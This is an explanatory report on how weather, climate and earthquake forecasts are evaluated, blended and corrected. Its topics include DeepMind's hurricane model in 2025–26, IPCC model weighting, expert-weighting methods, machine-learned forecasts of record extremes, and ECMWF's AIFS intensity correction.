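The 2025 results led the center and its research partners to start rebuilding the consensus aids to include DeepMind's model, according to CIRA's *New Publication* (2026). By June 2026 the model was in the simple averages for track, intensity and how far a storm's strong winds extend. The center did not list it among HCCA's members.

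TVCN weights its six members equally, so DeepMind's model gets only a sixth of the weight when all six are available. The 2025 results suggest that this is too little. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the model's average error was 41.4 miles, compared with 60.1 for the old consensus. If we treat these averages as typical errors and assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors, giving the model a sixth of the weight would produce an error of 54 miles. The best weight would be 83%, which would reduce the error to about 40 miles.

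This calculation is rough, since the correlation is a guess and nobody knew the 2025 errors in advance. But it helps answer a question Norcross raised after the season, whether a new average that includes Google's model would be the best forecast or the older models had become too weak to help. With these figures, adding Google's model at equal weight improves the old consensus a great deal, but the result is still much worse than Google's model alone. The older models would improve its track forecast only if they had a small weight, and not at all if the correlation were above about 0.69.

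### The 2026 season so far

The center published its full verification of 2025 at the end of March 2026, so official scores for 2026 are probably months away. The best figures available are preliminary ones from James Franklin, who used to run a branch of the center. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives his figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. In those figures, DeepMind's model led the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. It was still ahead in mid-October (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

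Most of the storms behind these figures were probably in the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic all season, only one of which became a hurricane. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* lists 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific and eight cyclones in the central Pacific, some of which had moved there from the east. DeepMind's model already led by 22% at five days in the eastern Pacific in 2025, so a pooled lead of 30% is weak evidence of how well it did in the Atlantic.

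The results for intensity were again closer. By September DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast, and HCCA was more accurate than either. If HCCA was still running without DeepMind's model, as the June list suggests, a well-weighted blend of older models was still the best guide to a storm's winds.

### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, shows why a specialist sometimes has to choose between models instead of averaging them. Three days before landfall, the main physics-based models predicted a track towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model predicted one to Florida. An average would have put the landfall somewhere in between, where neither kind of model predicted it. Such a forecast limits the worst possible error but is a poor basis for deciding which towns to evacuate.

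KSL reports that the center's forecasters kept their predictions close to DeepMind's model and forecast a Category 2 hurricane from the first advisory. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. An analysis by the company HurriLab, reported by Lowry, found that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least a day too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. HurriLab's founder, Hogsett, had earlier led the center's adoption of AI models, so an independent check would be useful.

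As with Melissa, the official forecast predicted the intensity of Isaias better than DeepMind's model did. Brennan said it was 20–40% more accurate, according to Infobae. He also said the model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

Forecasters have little evidence for deciding whether to trust the model in a particular storm. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Lowry told NPR that nobody knows why such models get a forecast right or wrong. This makes it hard for a specialist to identify a fact the model lacks, which would be the best reason to override it. For Isaias, Brennan cited the AI models' good record and said that their forecasts had changed less from run to run than those of the physics-based models. Both are sensible reasons to trust the AI models, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

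### What a steadier forecast costs

The main defence of the official forecast's larger track errors is that the forecast also has to be consistent. People planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. According to KJZZ, Brennan told NPR that human forecasters provide a lot of continuity.

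Over 2023–25, the center's four- and five-day track forecasts were both more accurate and steadier than those of HCCA and the leading American, European and British models. The simple consensus was about as accurate but less steady. These results don't cover DeepMind's model.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, showed a trade-off between consistency and accuracy. Lowry reports that DeepMind's forecasts at first shifted far more than the center's but had much smaller errors overall.

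The blending formula can show roughly how much accuracy a forecaster loses by keeping successive forecasts consistent. Suppose the newest guidance for a given hour has an error of 100 miles, and the previous forecast for that hour, made six hours earlier, has an error of 110. That increase is close to the rate at which official Atlantic errors grew between days four and five in 2025. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the most accurate blend gives the old forecast a weight of 27% and has an error of 98 miles. A specialist who moves the forecast halfway to the new guidance has an error just under 100 miles, so in this example halving the change is no less accurate than adopting the new guidance in full.

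Moving halfway leaves a larger error when the two forecasts' errors are more closely correlated. With a correlation of 1, the error is 105 miles. The old forecast also contains part of the one before it, and so on back through the storm. If all those errors were perfectly correlated and grew by 10 miles every six hours, a specialist who always moved halfway would eventually have an error of 110 miles.

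Smoothing that raises error by at most 10% is not enough to explain DeepMind's lead of up to 30% at five days. Forecasters may smooth more heavily than this, but more likely, they were still giving a lot of weight to weaker models. The center could check by having software apply the same smoothing to DeepMind's past forecasts and scoring the results for error and steadiness. If the smoothed forecasts kept most of their lead, the center could get steady forecasts from software, and specialists could spend their time deciding when a sudden shift is real.

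## Checking forecasts whose outcomes come years later

A hurricane forecaster finds out within five days whether a forecast was right. Someone who forecasts next winter's rainfall, the climate of 2050 or the earthquake shaking a bridge will face over 50 years has to judge the method by other evidence. The table lists the main kinds of evidence they can use.

| Substitute | How it works | What it cannot show |
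|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | Run the model over a past period and compare | Whether the match comes from tuning to that period |
| Held-back period | Keep some years out of all training and tuning | Whether the model can handle conditions unlike those years |
| Perfect-model test | Treat one model's simulation as the real world, and predict its later years from its earlier ones | Whether the real world behaves like that simulation |
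| Old projection | Score a published projection against what has happened since | How good today's models are |

*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing both physics-based and machine-learned climate models on the years since 2014. Those years are unusually well suited to testing because the historical simulations for CMIP6 end in 2014 and modellers tuned their models to earlier observations. Nearly a third of all warming to date has occurred since then.

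One study tested how much an extra decade of data could narrow a warming forecast. It treated one climate model's simulated temperatures as the truth and used a much simpler model to predict the simulated warming by 2050. With temperatures up to 2014, the plausible predictions spanned almost 1°C. Adding 2015–2025 cut the variance by about half, which narrowed the range by about 30%.

The extra decade helps because errors that cancelled in the past may not keep cancelling. The two invented models in the earlier table on cancelling errors both simulate 1.08°C of past warming. If greenhouse heating then rises by 0.5 W/m² and aerosol cooling falls by a quarter as the air gets cleaner, the model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling warms by another 0.48°C, while the one with low sensitivity and weak aerosol cooling warms by 0.29°C.

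Watson-Parris and colleagues caution that a single decade of global temperature can show that a model is inconsistent with the real world but cannot reliably rank the models that pass this test. The test will also be weaker for the next generation of models, because their developers already know how warm the decade was.

The protocol also includes physical checks, such as a stable energy balance, that don't need future observations. People set the thresholds for passing and will revise them as evidence accumulates. Only seven of the 60 CMIP6 models with usable output had run every experiment these checks require.

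### Seasonal outlooks

The Climate Prediction Center, part of the US weather service, publishes outlooks every month for three-month seasons up to about a year ahead. The outlooks give the chances that temperature and rainfall will be below, near or above normal. Each category covers a third of the seasons in a 30-year baseline, so a forecaster with no information would give each a 33% chance.

Forecasters combine statistical tools with physics-based models. The statistical tools use past relationships, such as the typical American winter during El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, and measure how far recent years have moved from the baseline. The physics-based models run many simulations of the atmosphere and ocean for the coming months. Forecasters long blended these results mainly by judgment. In 2006 the center introduced a consolidation, an objective method that weights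 the tools by past performance and corrects their biases, as a starting point for the official map.

The center uses the Heidke score, which counts how often the most likely category was right:

score = 100 × (hits − hits expected by chance) / (forecasts − hits expected by chance)

Chance alone would get the forecast category right at 100 of 300 places. A forecast that is right at 150 places has 50 more hits than chance, out of a possible 200 more, so its score is 100 × 50/200, or 25.

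The official outlooks have had modest skill. In 2008 Robert Livezey and Marina Timofeyeva reviewed the first decade of long-lead outlooks and traced most of the skill to strong El Niño and La Niña events and to the long-term warming trend. In 2012 Peitao Peng and colleagues examined 15 years of outlooks and found that forecasters had set the probability of warm seasons too low. A program that compares forecast probabilities with outcomes can correct that kind of error.

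Edward O'Lenic and colleagues at the center reported in 2008 that the objective consolidation had outscored the official temperature outlooks in a test on past seasons. The comparison somewhat favors the consolidation, because its developers, unlike the forecasters, could study those seasons.

A 2019 study by Michelle L'Heureux and colleagues suggests that forecasters are good at estimating the most likely outcome but worse at judging their own uncertainty, so the probabilities are better left to software. The study compared three ways of forecasting El Niño. In the first, forecasters chose the probabilities themselves. In the second, the probabilities came straight from a group of physics-based models. In the third, forecasters gave only their best estimate of the Pacific's temperature, and software used the size of past errors to turn it into probabilities. The third method scored better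 than the forecasters' own probabilities, which had been too cautious, and avoided the occasional large failures of the model-only method.

It takes decades to confirm small differences in forecasting skill from new outcomes alone. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a city a 40% chance of a warm winter every year. Over 30 winters we would expect 12 warm ones, compared with 10 if the true chance were 33%. The standard deviation is about 2.6 winters, which is larger than that difference, so the results could easily fail to show any skill. Combining results from several cities helps less than one might expect, because a warm winter usually affects many of them at once.

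### Scoring 17 old projections

Some climate projections are now old enough to score. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed global temperatures up to 2017.

A projection can be wrong because the model responds incorrectly to a given amount of heating, or because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. Nobody expects a climate model to predict energy policy, so Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection twice. First they compared the rate of warming with observations. Then they compared the warming for a given amount of extra heating:

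implied response (°C) = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in heating

Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.7 W/m² of heating. Suppose a projection assumed 2 W/m² of extra heating and predicted 1°C of warming, but the world got 1.5 W/m² and warmed by 0.75°C. The projection was a third too warm because it assumed too much heating. Its physics was right, since the predicted and observed figures both imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide (the warming divided by the heating, times 3.7).

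Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed rate of warming, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Fourteen were consistent with observations on the implied response.

The best-known case is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. The scenario they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But heating in that scenario grew 27% faster than in reality, largely because it overestimated methane and halocarbons, a family of gases that includes ozone-damaging ones. Adjusting for this (1.54 / 1.27) leaves about 21% too much warming for a given amount of heating, which is within the uncertainty. Part of the remaining gap comes from comparing the model's air temperatures with a record that uses water temperatures at sea.

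Separating emissions from physics can also make a projection look worse. One 1970 projection had a skill of 91% on the rate of warming, but only 41% on the implied response. Like several others from that decade, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which reduced the heating, so the two errors nearly cancelled.

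The overall result is good evidence that modellers understood the main causes of global warming decades ago, but weaker evidence about any particular model. "Consistent" means only that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observations included zero, so a projection with a short or noisy record can easily meet this test. The average skill was 69%, but only relative to a forecast of no warming. Three of the 17 projections came from one model run with different emissions. The scores cover global temperature, not regional rainfall.

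### Models that warm too fast

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had to decide in its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report how to treat a group of new models whose projected warming seemed too fast. In 18% of the CMIP6 models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually caused more than 5°C of warming, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). The IPCC put the chance of that much warming from a doubling at only about 5%.

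Earlier reports had mostly given every model an equal say. This time the IPCC combined two kinds of evidence for global temperature:

1. It took three published analyses that used observed warming to narrow the range of the CMIP6 projections, and averaged their results.
2. It ran an emulator, a very simple climate model, with a range of sensitivities based on physical understanding, measured warming and evidence of ancient climates.
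3. It combined the two sets of ranges into one assessed range for each emissions scenario.

The table compares that range with the raw model output, in °C of warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100. The figures come from *Future Global Climate* (Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, 2021), the report's chapter on projections.

| Emissions scenario | Middle 90% of models | IPCC's assessed 90% range |
|---|---|---|
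| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.6–2.0 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 1.4–3.0 | 1.2–2.6 |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 2.2–4.7 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 2.7–5.7 | 2.4–4.8 |

The assessment lowered the top of each range much more than the bottom. The IPCC also published the data and instructions needed to reproduce the result, so outsiders can check how much each choice affected it.

Lee and colleagues state that no method of weighting models works for every purpose and that expert judgment has to play a part. For most quantities other than temperature and sea level, they kept the models' range but lowered their confidence in it, treating the middle 90% of models as a "likely" range, a term the IPCC uses for a chance of at least 66%.

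They had reason to be careful about weighting. The previous IPCC report had selected models for Arctic sea ice by how well they matched the past. Later research showed that natural variability had distorted the selection, so some models may have matched the past by luck.

The new approach left a problem for anyone studying local effects, because the IPCC provided constrained projections only for global temperature and sea level. The Carbon Brief article, which has the same authors as a commentary in *Nature*, suggests discarding models that warm by less than 1.4°C or more than 2.2°C by the time carbon dioxide doubles. This reproduces the IPCC's global result but removes 40% of the models, some of which may simulate a region's rainfall well. A model's projection of drought in the American Southwest, for instance, has little to do with how much the model warms in response to carbon dioxide.

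Another option is to use every model's results for a chosen level of warming, such as 2°C, whatever year the model reaches it. This shows a planner what a world 2°C warmer would be like, but the planner needs a separate estimate of when that warming will arrive. The models that warm fastest are also useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, as *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues. Giving them less weight makes sense for a best estimate of global temperature, but someone designing a flood barrier may care most about those severe outcomes.

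### Earthquake hazard

An earthquake hazard forecast gives the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a certain strength within a set period, often 50 years. Large earthquakes on the same fault can be centuries apart, so forecasters have few past cases. They disagree about how fast faults move, which faults can break together and how quickly shaking fades with distance.

A logic tree shows the alternative answers to the uncertain questions behind a forecast. Each question is a fork, each possible answer is a branch, and experts give the branches at each fork weights that add up to 1. The weight of a full path is the product of the weights along it. For example, if experts give a weight of 0.4 to a slow-moving fault and 0.6 to a fast one, and 0.5 to each of two formulas for predicting ground shaking, then each path with the slow fault has a weight of 0.2 and each path with the fast one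 has a weight of 0.3.

| Path | Weight | Strong shaking per year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fault, formula A | 0.2 | 0.001 | 5% |
| Slow fault, formula B | 0.2 | 0.002 | 10% |
| Fast fault, formula A | 0.3 | 0.002 | 10% |
| Fast fault, formula B | 0.3 | 0.004 | 18% |
| Weighted average | | 0.0024 | 11% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − e^(−rate × years), which assumes that events occur independently at a steady average rate.

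California's official earthquake forecast, which Edward Field and colleagues published in 2014, has 1,440 paths, from seven forks with 2, 4, 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 branches. The four branches for how fast the faults slip have weights of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, which reflect the judgment of the scientists involved.

Moderate changes in the weights often matter less than people expect. Swapping the weights of the slow and fast faults in the table lowers the average chance only from 11% to 10%. Leaving out a branch can matter far more. Before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, Japan's official assessments did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake off that coast, and no choice of weights for the included branches could have corrected this.

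One site can hardly test a forecast that gives a 10% chance of strong shaking in 50 years. Even if the true chance were 20%, the site would still have an 80% chance of no strong shaking in that time. With 100 independent sites, we would expect about 10 to have strong shaking if the forecast were right and about 20 if the true chance were double. But real sites are not independent, because one earthquake can shake many of them.

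Seismologists therefore also test forecasts of smaller, more frequent earthquakes. In the first large contest of this kind, research groups submitted forecasts for California and nearby areas before the test began in 2006, so nobody could adjust a forecast to fit the results. The forecasts gave expected numbers of earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more in 7,682 map cells. Over five years, 31 such earthquakes occurred, but 16 were associated with a single magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Mexico. One of the most successful forecasts relied on the locations of small past earthquakes, but the contest could not show whether this method would also work for the rare earthquakes that destroy cities.

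A forecast for Parkfield, California, shows the danger of relying on a few past cases. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there since 1857, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 scientists at the US Geological Survey estimated a 95% chance that the next would come by 1993, but it came in 2004.

### Scoring the experts

When experts have to supply the weights or the forecast itself, organisers may be able to judge whom to trust from the experts' record on similar questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this, the classical model. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range they are 90% sure contains the true answer.

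With N questions, the method compares the share of true answers in each part of the expert's range (s) with the share that should fall there (p):

mismatch = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The four values of p are 5% for answers below the range, 45% for answers in its lower half, 45% for answers in its upper half and 5% for answers above it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The table gives scores for 20 questions, assuming the answers fall evenly on both sides of the median.

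| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.006 |

The method weights each expert by multiplying their calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It can also assign zero weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Overconfidence greatly reduces an expert's weight. If the experts in the last two rows are equally informative, the better-calibrated one gets about 100 times the weight of the other.

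Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions, and critics ask whether it beats giving everyone equal weight. Scoring the combined forecast on the same questions that set the weights would favour the method, so in a 2008 analysis Robert Clemen held back some of the questions. He found no clear advantage for performance weights. In a larger test of 33 studies, reported in 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke repeatedly set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights had the better overall score in 26 of the 33 studies.

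Performance weights gave forecasts that were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but somewhat less well calibrated. Someone who wants the narrowest defensible range may therefore prefer performance weights, but there is a reason to prefer equal weights if the main fear is being surprised, especially when there are only a few test questions.

In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used the classical model to combine the judgments of 22 experts on melting ice sheets. Their 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions extended above 2 metres. The model's test questions could show which experts knew the limits of their knowledge about ice sheets today, but nobody can yet check whether those experts are also better at forecasting 2100.

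### Record-breaking weather and a changing climate

A warmer climate may take machine-learned models beyond their training data, and record-breaking weather offers an early test of how they perform there. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026) examined cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke local monthly records from 1979–2017. For 2020, it covered 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind.

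Most of the machine-learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested had smaller errors than ECMWF's single physics-based forecast in ordinary conditions. In record-breaking conditions, the physics-based forecast was better at almost every lead time. The machine-learned models underestimated record heat, and their error grew the further the temperature exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models had a structural problem with unprecedented conditions.

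Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The models in the April study each produced one forecast, which their training had smoothed towards the average of the possible outcomes. Such a forecast will look too low on record days even if it is perfect. Suppose the correct forecast is 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. On days when the temperature breaks the record, it will average about 41°C, so the forecast will be about 3°C too low on average. On days when it passes 42°C, the forecast will be almost 5°C too low on average. The error therefore grows with the margin by which the record is broken.

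Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also selecting cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. The physics-based model still did better. But a fairer comparison uses ensembles, which can give a record some probability even when their average stays below it.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two machine-learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Three days ahead, the machine-learned ensembles had 21% and 24% smaller errors in their probabilities of record heat. Between 39% and 45% of records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the machine-learned ensembles. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based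 ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the machine-learned ensembles still gave better probabilities.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four machine-learned ensembles in the same year, at ranges of up to ten days. The ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble for record heat and cold at almost every range. Their advantage grew with larger margins for heat, but for wind it shrank with larger margins and at longer ranges.

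These results depend partly on data curation, because the datasets disagree about which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational starting states, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records than the machine-learned ensembles at some forecast ranges. They therefore also checked forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the machine-learned ensembles again did better, by 7–19%. The station comparison is the most convincing evidence, although the stations also contribute data to both datasets.

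The April finding is a good reason not to rely on a single machine-learned forecast for the strength of a record heatwave, but it does not show that machine-learned models in general fail on record events. KIT, the German university where Zhang works, lists possible remedies such as adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining machine-learned and physics-based models (KIT, 2026).

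A model that can forecast record-breaking weather a few days ahead may not be able to project the climate of 2050. In 2022 the climate was only slightly warmer than in the training years, and the starting state already contained much of the coming heat. At longer ranges the model has to produce more of the change itself. In 2025 Chris Kent and colleagues tested a machine-learned model called ACE2 on 23 past winters. It showed skill in forecasting the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that affects European winters, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcomes. But it had trouble with the extreme winter of 2009–10, which lay outside its training data.

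New forecasts will be a cleaner test than hindcasts. According to *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025), ECMWF's AI Weather Quest gives developers a common framework for comparing machine-learned forecasts made a few weeks to a season ahead.

For climate projections, Watson-Parris and colleagues propose perfect-model tests. A developer trains the machine-learned model on the historical part of a physics-based simulation, then uses it to predict the warmer decades that follow. The simulation already includes those decades, so the developer can check the prediction as soon as the model has run. A model that had only memorised how temperature and greenhouse gases rose together in the past should fail when emissions follow a different path. Repeating the test with several physics-based models would show whether the method can learn different responses to warming,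 though all of those models could be wrong about the real climate in the same way.

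## Finding an error and tracing it to its source

A bad score shows that a forecast failed, but not which step caused the failure. The error may come from an observation, the starting state, the model, the statistical correction or a forecaster's override. The override is easy to blame because it was the last change and a named person made it. A service can check which step was at fault only if it saved the forecast at every stage.

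### Scoring every stage

The procedure has four steps.

1. Save the observations with their quality-control flags, the starting state, the raw output, the corrected output and the issued forecast.
2. Score every stage on the same cases. If the saved raw output includes a stormy week that is missing from the issued forecasts, the forecasters will seem to have improved on the model when they only had easier weather.
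3. Compare the error at each stage with the usual error there, and find the earliest stage where it is abnormally large.
4. Rerun the system from that stage with one input removed or replaced. If most of the error disappears, that input was the main cause.

*Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (Trotta, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of ECMWF's machine-learned model, AIFS, before and after statistical correction by Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, using 569 weather stations. The correction, which relies on the model's errors over the previous 30 days, generally made the forecasts more accurate, but some bias remained. Trotta and colleagues attribute this to the correction's target, a gridded analysis whose own biases relative to the station readings would remain even if the weather model improved.

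They also found that the bias changed with forecast range, possibly because the correction for a ten-day forecast can only use forecasts made at least ten days earlier, so it responds slowly to a change of season.

### A failed forecast, stage by stage

Suppose a service forecasts a minimum of −2°C for a town and the temperature falls to −9°C. The forecaster had raised the corrected forecast by 1°C, expecting cloud that never arrived. The table uses invented numbers to show what the service finds in its archive.

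| Stage | Saved value | True value | Error | Usual size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station's snow report | 12 cm | 12 cm | 0 cm | 1 cm |
| Snow depth in the starting state | 0 cm | 12 cm | −12 cm | 2 cm |
| Raw minimum temperature | −2°C | −9°C | +7°C | 2.0°C |
| Corrected minimum | −3°C | −9°C | +6°C | 1.5°C |
| Issued minimum | −2°C | −9°C | +7°C | 1.4°C |

The station reported the snow correctly, but the saved flags show that an automatic check rejected the report because the snow depth had been zero the day before. The model therefore started with bare ground. Snow insulates the air from the warmth of the soil, so the real night was much colder than the simulated one.

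The service then reruns the forecast to confirm the cause.

| Rerun | Final minimum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | −2°C | +7°C |
| Override removed | −3°C | +6°C |
| Snow report restored | −8°C | +1°C |
| Snow report restored and override removed | −9°C | 0°C |

The missing snow caused 6°C of the error and the override caused 1°C. Here the two effects add up, but in a real system one change can alter the effect of another, so the last row is worth running. The service should also repeat the test with an ensemble, because small differences between runs can grow by chance. If restoring the snow cools nearly every run by about 6°C, the diagnosis is sound.

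Even then, the service shouldn't change the quality-control rule because of one night. A rule that accepts reports of sudden snow will also accept some typing errors, so someone should rerun a whole winter with the new rule and count how many of each it accepts.

An input test can mislead if the input also carries other information. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, a machine-learned model received forecasters' written discussions as an input. Forecasters issue these discussions at least three hours after the time of the other inputs, and they have newer observations and other models' forecasts when they write them. The test therefore measures the value of everything in the text, including information beyond the forecasters' own judgment.

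### The European model's weak hurricanes

In 2025 AIFS had a large fault in its forecasts of storm intensity that was hard to see in its average scores. Local 10 reported that across the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, AIFS had smaller track errors than the National Hurricane Center's official forecast, but its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple baseline. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) shows a forecast of Hurricane Melissa in which AIFS never took the storm beyond tropical-storm strength, which ends at 63 knots, although Melissa reached 160 knots.

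Nearly all of AIFS's error in forecasting maximum winds worldwide came from forecasts that were too weak. Its mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction, was 28.9 knots. Its bias, which is the average with direction included, was −28.8 knots. Errors that are too high cancel errors that are too low when the bias is calculated. The two scores are nearly equal in size because almost nothing cancelled.

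Over the same period, AIFS had errors 5–15% lower than ECMWF's physics-based model for most variables, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The evaluation mentioned the weak cyclones, but such errors barely change a global average. Suppose a model's winds are wrong by 60 knots across the 100-km-wide core of a storm and by 6 knots everywhere else. The core covers about 1/65,000 of the Earth's surface, so it raises the average squared error only from 36 to 36.05. A service has to score rare, dangerous weather separately to detect such a fault.

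The fault also occurs in other machine-learned models and in midlatitude storms. Dacre found that the models' peak winds in these storms were too weak, even at short range, while ECMWF's physics-based forecast had no such bias.

### Testing the cause

Developers suspected several causes, including the coarse grid, the training data and the squared-error loss, which favors smooth forecasts. In January 2026, ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* described a test of another possible cause, the multi-step training that Germany's weather service had avoided in its own model. ECMWF and Belgian researchers trained three versions of a model similar to AIFS and scored their forecasts of cyclones from 2022 to 2024.

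| Training | Track | Central pressure |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only, single six-hour steps | Similar to the physics-based model | Storms clearly too weak |
| ERA5, then operational data with multi-step training | Much better | Storms far too weak |
| ERA5, then operational data with single steps | Most of the improvement kept | Similar to the physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours |

The second and third versions differed only in the multi-step training, so that training must have caused much of the weakness. Comparing the first and third versions suggests that ERA5 contributed too, though the third also had more training. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm. For Cyclone Mocha in 2023, the four-day forecast of central pressure was 971 hPa with multi-step training and 946 hPa without it, and the observed value was 944 hPa.

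This test scored pressure, and errors in wind may be harder to fix. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring that AIFS's 31 km grid cannot resolve. The training data also understate them. *An adaptive learning approach for tropical cyclone intensity correction* reports an error of 68 knots in ERA5's maximum winds in tropical cyclones, and 19 knots after a simple linear correction.

ECMWF could not simply drop the multi-step training, because doing so also made the model less accurate on general scores.

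### The August 2026 correction

*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ECMWF and the University of Cambridge presented in August 2026. A second machine-learning system predicts the error in AIFS's forecast of a storm's intensity and adjusts the forecast by that amount, without changing AIFS itself. The system combines decision trees, which use 112 quantities calculated mostly from the forecast, with a neural network that uses the forecast atmosphere around the storm. It was trained on cyclones from 2016 to 2024, with rapidly intensifying storms counted double.

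Allen and colleagues then tested the correction on data from 2025, which they had kept out of training. All figures are for maximum wind in knots, averaged over forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead.

| | AIFS | Corrected AIFS | Google DeepMind | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | none issued |
| Bias, worldwide | −28.8 | −1.9 | −4.2 | none issued |
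| Error, Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Error, rapid intensification | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| Bias, rapid intensification | −71.1 | −19.5 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

The correction reduced the worldwide error by a factor of almost three. Adding the same amount to every forecast would have done much less. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, adding 35 knots would have removed the average bias but left rapidly intensifying storms 36 knots too weak.

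The corrected forecasts of rapid intensification are still about 20 knots too low. Allen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of timing the intensification, but part of the error comes from selecting cases by their outcome. As with record heat, even a perfect forecast will look too low if we score it only on storms that turned out unusually strong. The differences between the corrected model, Google's model and the official forecast are too small to rank them from one season. The official forecast also came out sooner than the other two, which puts it at a slight disadvantage.

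The main test used starting positions and strengths for each storm that analysts had reconstructed after the season, which forecasters don't have in real time. Allen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the estimates available when each forecast began. The error rose by at most 0.3 knots, so better starting data do not explain the good result.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did most of the coding, and designed, trained and evaluated the system in a few hours. One scientist directed the work, set the goal, chose how to judge skill and checked the results. The AI's first solution was too complicated, so the scientist had it simplify the system. The simpler version was no less accurate.

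Hurricane forecasters benefited little from the correction in 2026. As of September, it applied only to AIFS's single forecast, not to the ensembles that forecasters prefer, and Lowry advised readers to stay wary of weak hurricanes in those ensembles. ECMWF planned to run the correction in real time and evaluate it with forecasters. A Chinese group had already run a similar correction operationally in the 2025 typhoon season, as Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction*.

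### When to correct and when to retrain

A correction can remove a recurring error if the model's output helps to predict it. AIFS made storms too weak, but its output still included information related to their real strength, such as the surrounding temperature and humidity. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) found that even linear formulas could extract useful information about intensity from the output of other machine-learned models.

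But ECMWF's correction changes only two numbers, the storm's highest wind and its lowest pressure. It leaves AIFS's map of winds around the storm unchanged, so someone who used that map to forecast a storm surge would still underestimate the surge. The correction also can't help if AIFS fails to develop a storm at all.

Retraining can change the whole forecast. The version of the model without multi-step training gave Cyclone Mocha a lower central pressure while keeping the pressures further out realistic. Google instead included the recorded intensities of past storms in its training data, according to Local 10. Machine-learned models also sometimes produce impossible values such as negative rainfall, which software used to remove afterwards. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes building limits into the model to prevent such values.

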